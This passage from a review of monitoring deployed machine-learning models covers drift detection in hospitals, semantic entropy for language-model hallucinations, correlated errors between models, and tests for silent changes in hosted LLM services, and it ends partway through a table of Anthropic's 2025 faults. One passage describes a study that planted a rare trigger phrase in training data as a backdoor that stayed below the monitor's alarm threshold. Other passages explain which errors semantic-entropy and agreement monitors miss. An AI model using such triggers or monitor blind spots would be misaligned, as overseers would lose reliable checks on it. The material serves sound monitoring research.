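Accuracy in January, the first period, may also be inflated. Increasing the training set from 300 to 4,000 messages raised accuracy from 72% to 87% in January, but only from 71% to 76% in February. The larger gain in January would occur if some of that month's test messages had also been in the training set. Excluding January lowers the rank correlation for Telegram from 0.60 to about 0.2.

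On the Reddit data, the uncertainty signal rose by less than 0.03, from 0.241 in 2019 to 0.268 in 2022, and then levelled off, while the error rose by 0.19, from 0.153 to 0.345 by 2023.

The monitor was more useful for choosing which cases to leave to a person. When the Telegram model answered only the 70% of messages that the monitor rated least risky, its error fell from 29% to 23%. When it answered only the least risky 50%, its error fell to 19%. On Reddit, the same cutoffs reduced the error from 32% to 27% and 23%, respectively. A signal can therefore help pick out doubtful cases even when its average predicts overall accuracy poorly.

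### Explanations that stay the same

Explanation stability is another signal that needs no labels. Methods such as SHAP calculate how much each input feature contributed to each prediction, so a monitor can check whether the model still relies on the same features.

Zafar and colleagues compare ranked lists of the most important features before and after a shift, measuring the overlap between the lists and the share of positions that hold the same feature. If the top two of five features swap places, the overlap is still 100%, but only 60% of the positions match.

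They found that SHAP explanations can look stable while a model's reliability collapses. In some cases, false positives rose sharply for protected groups while feature importance stayed the same. Most of their tests added strong artificial noise to the inputs, but one trained a model on household spending data from 2017–2019 and tested it on data from 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

A fixed model's rules don't change, so it may keep relying on the same features even after they stop predicting the outcome. In the hypothetical lender's model, employment type would be the most important feature both before and after layoffs made salaried applicants riskier.

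In the Telegram study, the stability measure was 0.128 in every month for the model trained on 4,000 messages, while accuracy fell from 87% to 66%. The measure depended on the amount of training data, and for a fixed model it did not respond to changes in the messages.

Explanation stability may be better at detecting a change in the model itself. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare phrase in the training messages so that the retrained model would treat it as a sign of heavy forwarding. As they planted it in more messages, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Accuracy on similarly altered messages improved, but the explanations' distance from their reference grew from 0.098 to 0.177. Even the strongest attack stayed below the study's alarm threshold of 0.20.

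### Lead times

None of these replays measured a lead time. The census replay scored estimates without setting an alarm threshold, and the Lending Club replay had thresholds but did not measure when the model's accuracy fell.

Shakhovska and colleagues state that their monitor anticipates errors "up to six years ahead". But they compared each period's uncertainty with the error in the same period, and the last Reddit period was only four years after the first. Their result shows how uncertainty and error moved together, but they did not measure a time lag between the two.

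The study also describes an early warning on Telegram in February, before confident errors became common. The warning was based on coverage, the share of cases in which the true label is in the model's set of plausible labels. Measuring coverage requires labels, so a team without them could not have received the warning. February's coverage was also 0.89, above the study's own minimum acceptable coverage of 0.88.

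An estimator like PAPE could still detect degradation long before slow labels arrive. If the lender with the 18-month label window receives 500 applications a month and the mix of applicants changes in January, a batch of 2,000 would be full by the start of May, 14 months before the January labels are complete. Smaller batches would allow an earlier alarm but make the estimate less precise. When Białek and colleagues varied the batch size from 100 to 5,000 for one model of employment in California, every method was less accurate on the smaller batches.

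## Evidence from hospitals

A hospital's patients, equipment and treatments can all change within weeks, which makes hospitals a hard test for label-free monitoring. Most of the evidence comes from old records. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) point out in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that studies of how clinical models degrade over time mostly use research data sets instead of predictions from a running system. Their own study and a count of sepsis alerts in early 2020 are exceptions.

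### Alerts from live systems

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, by Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), used the model's live scores from November 2019 to April 2020. They counted at most one alert per patient per day and aligned the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

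| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would only have raised the original 953 daily alerts from 9% to 14% of the number of patients. The rest of the increase in that percentage came from 410 additional alerts a day.

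Staff could not tell from the jump whether the model had become less accurate. Suppose 20% of the original alerts were correct, and that this did not change. The overall share would fall to 14% if all 410 additional alerts were false, or rise to 44% if they were all correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, but the additional alerts probably included both correct and false ones. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many alerts may have pointed to people who really were deteriorating. But hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis, a different illness.

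The count did reflect how much work the alerts were causing. The University of Michigan paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses said there were too many. Pausing them was reasonable even without accuracy figures, since correct alerts can also disrupt care when staff are overstretched. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had started to rise one week after the first case, when the number of alerts was still slightly below normal. Monitoring that share might have given a week or two of warning about the workload, but it is unknown whether the warning would also have come before a loss of accuracy.

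Davis and colleagues had both outcomes and live scores for two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. This number jumped in February 2021, and the median afterward was 136, so precision fell from about 5% to 0.7%. The hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Within the original group, the median was only 22. Staff could have explained the drop from a log of changes to the system, without any statistical test.

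### Detecting change in stored X-rays and patient records

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared tracking a model's performance with testing for changes in its data. The study reanalysed 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The model predicted 14 findings, such as pneumonia. One detector tested for changes in the images, another tested for changes in the model's outputs (black-box shift detection), and a third combined the two.

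The analysis of COVID-19's arrival compared samples of 500 images from periods of at least 30 days, with a 30-day gap between periods. The combined detector flagged the start of the first wave and, after a delay, its end. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor stand-in for data drift. For someone who wants to know about harm, the same result could mean that the detector raised a false alarm. It does not settle the matter, because a stable average can hide a loss:

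- An average over 14 findings can stay level while the model gets worse at one of them. When Kore and colleagues raised the share of images from one hospital site, the averages changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings changed more.
- Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings. The model could not lose points for failing to recognise it.

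They also artificially replaced between 5% and 50% of a sample with patients from one group. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients over 65. Part of the reason may be that younger patients were only 6% of the total, so an extra 5% nearly doubled their share. Group size does not explain everything, since the detector was more sensitive to extra inpatients (57% of the total) than to extra outpatients (19%).

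The detector picked up an increase in male patients only when it had 4,000 images and 40% of them were replaced with images of men. If half of the patients were men to begin with, that would raise their share to 70%. With 500 images, it did not detect even a 50% replacement. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, which would use up much of the lead time. The detector that used only the model's outputs was nearly as sensitive as the combined one, so a hospital without access to the images would lose little sensitivity.

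In Toronto, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested an output-based detector on stored records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals. They simulated the deployment of a model that predicted, every 24 hours, whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector flagged several changes:

- admissions from nursing homes and from other acute-care hospitals;
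- younger patients, more strongly the younger they were;
- the use of a model trained at community hospitals in academic hospitals, but not the reverse;
- changes at one hospital in how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ran (blood tests used for heart failure and blood clots).

It did not flag a change in the ratio of men to women, or two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage. It also detected no shift for the pandemic period as a whole, although it did detect one in April 2020 with a 14-day rolling window.

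Model performance fell alongside the flagged changes. When the community-hospital model was used at academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. After the changes in testing, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. But the main article gives no false alarm rate and describes losses only for shifts that the detector had flagged, so it cannot show how often the detector would react to a harmless change. D3M's test on hospital records did examine this.

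Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model, and report that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They report that it raised AUROC by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. That gain is hard to accept because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have had to fall to 0.56 or lower, close to guessing. The result also depends on labels, since retraining requires them even if the alarm does not.

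### Alarms on retinal images, harmful and harmless

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) report false alarms in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, which uses 130,486 stored retinal images from California. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, on a five-step scale. They then simulated new periods that contained only one group of patients or images.

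The most sensitive detector tested was a second classifier trained to distinguish old images from new ones. The table shows this detector's alarm rate for samples of 500 images and the model's results for the same group. "Cases found" is the share of patients with moderate or worse disease whom the model identified.

| New period contains only | Accuracy of grading | Cases found | Alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
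| The original mix | 87% | 66% | about 5% |
| Women | 88% | 66% | 4% |
| Latin American patients | 87% | 66% | close to 100% |
| White patients | 90% | 54% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 84% | 66% | 100% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 84% | 82% | 100% |

The detector's false alarm rate of about 5% applies to periods in which nothing changed. Switching to only Latin American patients did not affect the model's performance, but the detector flagged the switch almost every time once it had 2,000 training images. These alerts are also false alarms if the aim is to detect worse performance.

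The table also shows that whether a shift harms performance depends on the measure used. Among white patients, the model graded more images correctly but missed more of the people who needed treatment. Among patients with other eye diseases, it graded fewer images correctly but missed fewer of the people who needed treatment. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that a shift does not necessarily mean poor performance.

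Koch and colleagues also tried Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the model's predictions. These matched the classifier in detecting other eye diseases, but were less sensitive to most other changes and missed the switch to Latin American patients. Missing that switch is the right result for a monitor meant to detect harm, because performance had not changed, though the researchers count it as a failure.

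The output tests need no training on new images, whereas the classifier was usually trained on 1,000 of them before being tested on another 500. Smaller test samples worked for obvious changes. With 100 images, the classifier detected the presence of other eye diseases every time and lower image quality 81% of the time. With 30, the rates were 85% and 29%. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a switch to images from only women 79% of the time, but that change barely affects the model, so missing it does little harm.

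### Agreement between models on brain scans

A monitor can look for doubtful results one at a time instead of testing a whole batch. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five networks to find bleeding in the brain on CT scans and compared their answers with those of a commercial detector. A hospital can make this comparison without access to the commercial product's internals. They tested the method retrospectively on 2,919 scans.

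| Commercial detector | All five networks agree with it | At least one disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 |

If any disagreement counted as a warning, the monitor would flag 454 of the 592 errors (77%) and 848 of the 2,327 correct results (36%), so only 35% of its warnings would point to errors.

Fang and colleagues used stricter rules. The monitor gave a warning only if at least three of the five networks disagreed with a report of bleeding, or if all five disagreed with a report of no bleeding. They then assumed that a radiologist would review every flagged scan and always read it correctly. They also resampled the scans to imitate settings where bleeding is more or less common. The next table gives the resulting relative gain in accuracy and the rate of unnecessary reviews.

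| Scans with bleeding | Gain when the detector reports bleeding | Unnecessary reviews | Gain when it reports none | Unnecessary reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues see a clear benefit only where corrected errors outnumber false alarms, which excludes negative results in the settings where bleeding is rarer. Their comparison gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a corrected error. In the bottom row, 1,000 negative results would yield about 4 corrected errors and 14 unnecessary reviews. Since each error is a missed brain haemorrhage, many hospitals would probably accept the extra reviews.

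The more serious weakness is that disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the models share. The published counts imply that the commercial detector missed 532 of 1,315 haemorrhages, and in 117 of those cases all five networks missed the bleeding too. Most of these 117 were very faint. Disagreement equals error only when the models' votes are as uncertain as the labels, but here the models all agreed on the wrong answer. A radiologist who saw full agreement might look less carefully at these scans.

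Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement from week to week as a sign of falling performance, but they did not test this. They report results for individual scans, so they do not give a detection rate for harmful shifts or a lead time.

In radiology, labels can also be extracted from the reports radiologists already write, so nobody has to annotate scans. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues evaluated a commercial detector on 332,809 head scans from 37 US practices and studied whether a language model could automate the monitoring. Kore and colleagues warn that automatic labelling can drift as well. For example, doctors tend to write more negatively about obese patients, so the extracted labels could become less accurate if the number of obese patients rises.

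### When treatment changes the label

Kopanitsa pointed out that a warning can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would develop sepsis without treatment. Staff give antibiotics early and prevent half of these cases. The records show 20 cases among the 100 flagged patients, so the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 40%, and it would appear even lower if the treatment were more effective.

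A label-free estimate calibrated on data from before the model's launch would still be 40%. This correctly forecasts what would happen without treatment, but it is 20 points above the figure calculated from the labels. The same gap would appear if the model had become overconfident. To tell these two explanations apart, a hospital would need comparable patients who were flagged but not treated early, and it often cannot withhold treatment for that purpose.

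Davis and colleagues faced this ambiguity with their second live model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no clear trend for two and a half years, then may have started to fall in the last year of the study. The hospital might have become better at preventing readmissions, or the model might have started to overestimate risk. Some patients may also have gone to a different hospital, which the records would not show.

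Retraining can make the problem worse. If the hospital in the example retrained its sepsis model on the new records, the model would learn that patients with these warning signs are at lower risk, and it might stop flagging them. Subasri and colleagues list such feedback loops among the dangers of continual updating.

Treatments introduced for other reasons can have the same effect. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines existed, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death once most patients were vaccinated. If vaccinated patients' X-rays looked like those of earlier patients, this would be a concept shift, and the model's outputs would show no sign of it.

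### New equipment and small patient groups

New scanners, software versions and imaging procedures can suddenly change a model's inputs even when the patients stay the same. The experiments offer little evidence on such changes. Kore and colleagues kept only images from the ten most common devices, about 98% of the total, and the only technical change Koch and colleagues studied was image quality. In Toronto, the detector did not flag a real change of troponin test. Hospitals usually know when they are replacing equipment, so they can label a sample of cases right afterwards instead of waiting for an alarm.

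Small groups of patients are harder to monitor, even with labels. Suppose a group makes up 5% of patients and the model's accuracy for them falls from 90% to 70%. Overall accuracy drops by one point, too little for a monitor with a three-point tolerance to flag. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of clinical AI evaluation, warns that stable overall figures can hide drift in vulnerable groups and recommends monitoring the groups separately.

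Monitoring each patient group separately leaves few cases per group. Koch and colleagues' model detected only 50% of the cases of moderate or worse disease among Native American patients, the lowest share for any ethnic group. Their test set contained 261 images from these patients, and the other published figures imply that about 45 showed such disease, so the margin of error is around 15 percentage points either way. If the share fell to 40%, the hospital could not distinguish the drop from chance.

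Small hospitals have the same problem of small samples even when they include all their patients. Davis and colleagues suggest that these hospitals could pool their data through health information exchanges, which already share records between providers. Pooling would give larger samples, but averaging across hospitals could hide a fault at one of them.

The lack of timely labels also limits which methods hospitals can borrow from industry. A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) explains that a well-designed chart detects important changes as quickly as possible while keeping false alarms below a set rate. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023) considers such charts unsuitable for breast screening because the true outcome is known too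 long after the prediction, and compares distributions with a known reference instead. A chart of the model's outputs would avoid the delay, but it would only detect that the outputs had changed, not whether the model had become less accurate.

### What radiologists and regulators ask for

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) wrote *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* as a joint statement of five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They ask hospitals to check a model's accuracy on their own patients before using it and to keep monitoring for drifts in accuracy afterwards. They consider this even more important for systems that work autonomously or continue to learn. They also warn that tired or overstretched radiologists may accept a system's mistakes. A monitor that uses radiologists' reports as labels could then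 miss those mistakes.

According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), most deployed radiology systems lack robust performance monitoring. The brief suggests that governments consider requiring vendors to provide such monitoring. Fang and other developers of the brain-scan monitor co-wrote the brief, so they have an interest in the recommendation.

In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices must already run a surveillance system after a product goes on sale. Koch and colleagues describe how a shift detector could fit into this system. An alarm would start an investigation into the cause and the possible harm, and the manufacturer would act only if the investigation found a reason to. This process suits a detector that cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

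US policy is less settled. In draft guidance quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that manufacturers should generally have a plan to monitor a device's performance after it reaches the market. When the agency later asked for comments on monitoring, two manufacturers' associations replied that existing quality-control rules were enough, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The FDA also runs research projects on detecting unfamiliar inputs, monitoring data drift and evaluating models across several sites.

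On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for public comments on several topics, including monitoring after a device goes on sale. The paper sets no new requirements. In November, the head of ECRI, a patient safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part, but that its head gave no timetable.

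## Evidence from large language models

The generative models in the FDA's discussion paper write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. Two correct answers rarely use the same words, so a monitor that compared them character by character would almost always find disagreement. Many language models also run on a provider's servers, where the provider can change them without telling anyone, so users have to watch for changes in the model as well as in their data.

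### Entropy over meanings

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times (they used ten), with settings that let the answers vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. Another language model judges this.
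3. Compute the entropy of the groups from the probability p of each meaning.

The main version calculates p from the probabilities the model gave to its words. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, so it also works for a service that returns only text. The two versions performed about equally well.

Suppose someone asks when a company was founded, and seven answers mean 1998, two mean 1997 and one means 2001. The entropy is

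0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80 nats

(a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The wording within each group makes no difference.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy | Answers that differ from the most common one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |
| 9, 1 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 | 90% |

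Entropy and simple disagreement can rank questions differently. The 7, 2, 1 split has higher entropy than the even split because it contains more meanings, although its most common answer accounts for a larger share of the responses.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Its average AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher entropy than a random right one, was 0.790. The average AUROC was 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled answers. The classifier did even worse when the new questions came from a different source than its training data.

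These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral with at most 70 billion parameters, and asking the model about its own answer seemed to work better as models got larger. The researchers also withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them.

Later work has addressed how much computation semantic entropy requires and how reliable it is. A monitor that samples ten answers per question must generate 10,000 extra answers for every 1,000 questions and compare their meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a Bayesian estimate that takes less computation. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of its answers, which makes semantic entropy unreliable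 on its own. The version that only counts answers does not use those probabilities directly, but the model still samples its answers from them.

The AUROC measures how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones within a set of questions. Monitoring instead requires the average entropy over a stream of questions to rise when accuracy falls. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers, 80 are wrong and vary from sample to sample, with an entropy of 1.2 each, and 20 are wrong in the same way every time. All the consistent answers, right or wrong, have an entropy of 0.1. In the next month's 1,000 answers, 60 are wrong and vary, while 120 are wrong and consistent. The error rate has risen from 10% to 18%, but the average entropy has fallen from 0.19 to 0.17.

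The average share of the largest meaning group could also be used to estimate accuracy, as a classifier's mean confidence is, and it would depend on calibration in the same way.

### Wrong answers that do not vary

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that depend on chance. In their example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes names the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They state that the method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception or makes systematic reasoning errors.

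Such errors can also appear in a model that used to be right. Suppose a shop's chatbot learned that customers have 30 days to return goods, and the shop then cuts the period to 14. All ten samples say 30 days, so the entropy is zero both before and after the change. This is a concept shift like the one that affected the lender's salaried applicants, and sampling more answers cannot reveal it.

Semantic entropy can also miss a false claim within a longer text. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the measure to single claims by drawing 25 answers to the same prompt and checking whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If all 25 support a false claim, its entropy is zero.

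The AUROC of 0.790 covers all errors, including consistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations made up a large part of their models' mistakes. A model with fewer confabulations could have a lower error rate and still be harder to monitor this way, because a larger share of its errors would be consistent.

### Errors that different models share

Comparing a model's answers with those of a different model could expose errors that the first makes every time, provided the second does not make them too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

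| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice among wrong options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models.

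Using a second model from a different company only slightly reduces the chance that both models make the same mistake. On Helm, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer on about 2 percentage points more of the questions they both missed than models from different companies did. Accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy went with a rise of more than 5 points, so more accurate models are more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or a base architecture added about 7 or 8 points.

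Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because question writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute to the link with accuracy, since two good models would then agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. But a monitor that relies on agreement would miss a shared error whatever its cause.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, and a second model used as a checker also gets 120 of those 200 wrong. If both chose among the wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 40 questions, and disagreement would expose the other 160 errors. At the 60% rate of matching wrong answers from Helm, they would match on 72, and disagreement would expose only 128 errors.

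Shared errors can also hide part of a decline. Suppose the first model now gets another 100 questions wrong. The checker is right on 70 of these, so the models no longer agree on them. The checker was already wrong on the other 30, and the models now give the same wrong answer on 18 of them. Agreement falls by 5.2 percentage points, while accuracy falls by 10.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for other models. The judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. They recommend using true labels to measure this bias for each pair of model and judge. A correction measured once may become outdated if the monitored model gets worse, because the bias depends on how accurate the model is compared with the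 judge.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift

A user can detect changes in a hosted model's service by sending the same questions at different times and checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) did this with the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI offered these as separate versions, so the experiment compared known releases and did not look for an unannounced change.

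The most widely reported result came from asking GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes no smaller than 30. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these prime too, while the June version nearly always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and that the update had changed the default guess. In the transcripts they examined, the March version listed the divisors it needed to check but did not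 carry out the divisions.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test. GPT-4's accuracy on all 1,000 numbers was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. If the March version's results on the primes were the same as in the original test, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites, which looks like evidence of real ability.

Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, which can be seen from the last digit. The March version could have scored roughly 70% by calling those numbers composite and all others prime. This would reconcile the two tests, since Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors to rule out such shortcuts.

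The change still mattered to users, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can break a product built on the model. Its effect on accuracy, however, depended on the numbers users sent. Half the numbers in the enlarged test were prime, compared with about 11% of all numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. On numbers drawn at random from that range, the June version would have been right about 89% of the time by calling nearly everything composite. The March version would have been right about 73% of the time, if it did as well on composites as estimated above. The relevant measure for monitoring is accuracy on the user's own questions.

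Chen and colleagues recorded two signals that need no labels. The first was the average length of GPT-4's answers to the prime questions, which fell from 638 characters to 4 because the June version ignored the instruction to reason step by step. The second was how often the final answer changed between versions, including on a second task, counting "happy numbers" (numbers that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their squared digits).

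| Happy-number task | Accuracy in March | Accuracy in June | Final answers that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% | 35.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 48.2% | 77.2% |

More answers changed for GPT-3.5, which improved, than for the model that got worse, so the amount of change did not show whether accuracy had risen or fallen. Answer length moved in the same direction as accuracy on both tasks, with GPT-3.5's answers becoming longer and more accurate. But this link depends on the task, because a model that stopped adding unnecessary explanations to simple answers would produce shorter text without losing accuracy.

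### Testing whether a service still runs the same model

Chen and colleagues compared scores and summary measures. A test for change can instead compare the answers themselves. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. They score the similarity of two answers by how many positions hold the same character, then compute

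distance = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If answers are 30% similar within each set but only 25% similar between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and checks how often the shuffled distance is at least as large.

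In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. The alterations included watermarking and storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money. The test detected the mildest reduction in precision much less often.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. One service's version of a Llama model differed from the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 did. Together AI's services passed every test. Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses.

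A flagged service is not necessarily giving worse answers. On programming tasks, the distance accounted for only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between versions. These differences were absolute values, so even a perfect correlation would not have shown which version was better. Sometimes the distance was large because two versions failed in different ways, with one producing faulty code and the other producing nonsense.

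The test also helps to check services that resell access to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied it to three resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" gave answers statistically distinct from those of the official models on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

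### Cheaper tests that react to tiny changes

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" and asking for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods.

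The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by training them further, removing weights or adding noise. The table shows how well three methods distinguished altered models from unaltered ones, and what hourly monitoring would cost at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |
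| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The algebra questions need an answer key but no new labels, because the tester can reuse them indefinitely. They measure accuracy directly, though only in algebra.

Chauvin and colleagues next monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of when the models changed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed. They attribute this to a superficial change in how the service splits text into tokens. Their method would count that as a change, but a test for harm probably should not.

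In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes in a model using only the text it returns. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. They look for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, then request answers with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, at its lowest setting.

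When two tokens are nearly tied, a small model update can change the output sharply at low temperature. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01 above the other's. At a temperature of 1, the split between the two tokens moves only from 50/50 to about 50.2/49.8. At a temperature of 0.001, the difference becomes 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, so the favoured token appears e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often as the other, and a prompt that used to give two different answers almost always gives one.

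The method sends many random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. On altered copies of nine models, it reached an AUROC of 0.90, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that needed only text reached 0.88 and cost $67.

Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. In one case, a public notice confirmed that Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion, which may well have been better. A test that can detect a single step of further training will also detect many harmless changes. The methods in both studies therefore suit a team that wants to know when to rerun a labelled evaluation. Neither study gives a detection rate for losses of accuracy on users' tasks.

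### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Incident reports show which signals people noticed during real failures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Start | Reported effect | Main fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service sent some requests to servers configured for longer inputs | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | September 4 |
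| Misconfigured servers made unlikely tokens too probable | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers, and obvious errors in code | September 2 |
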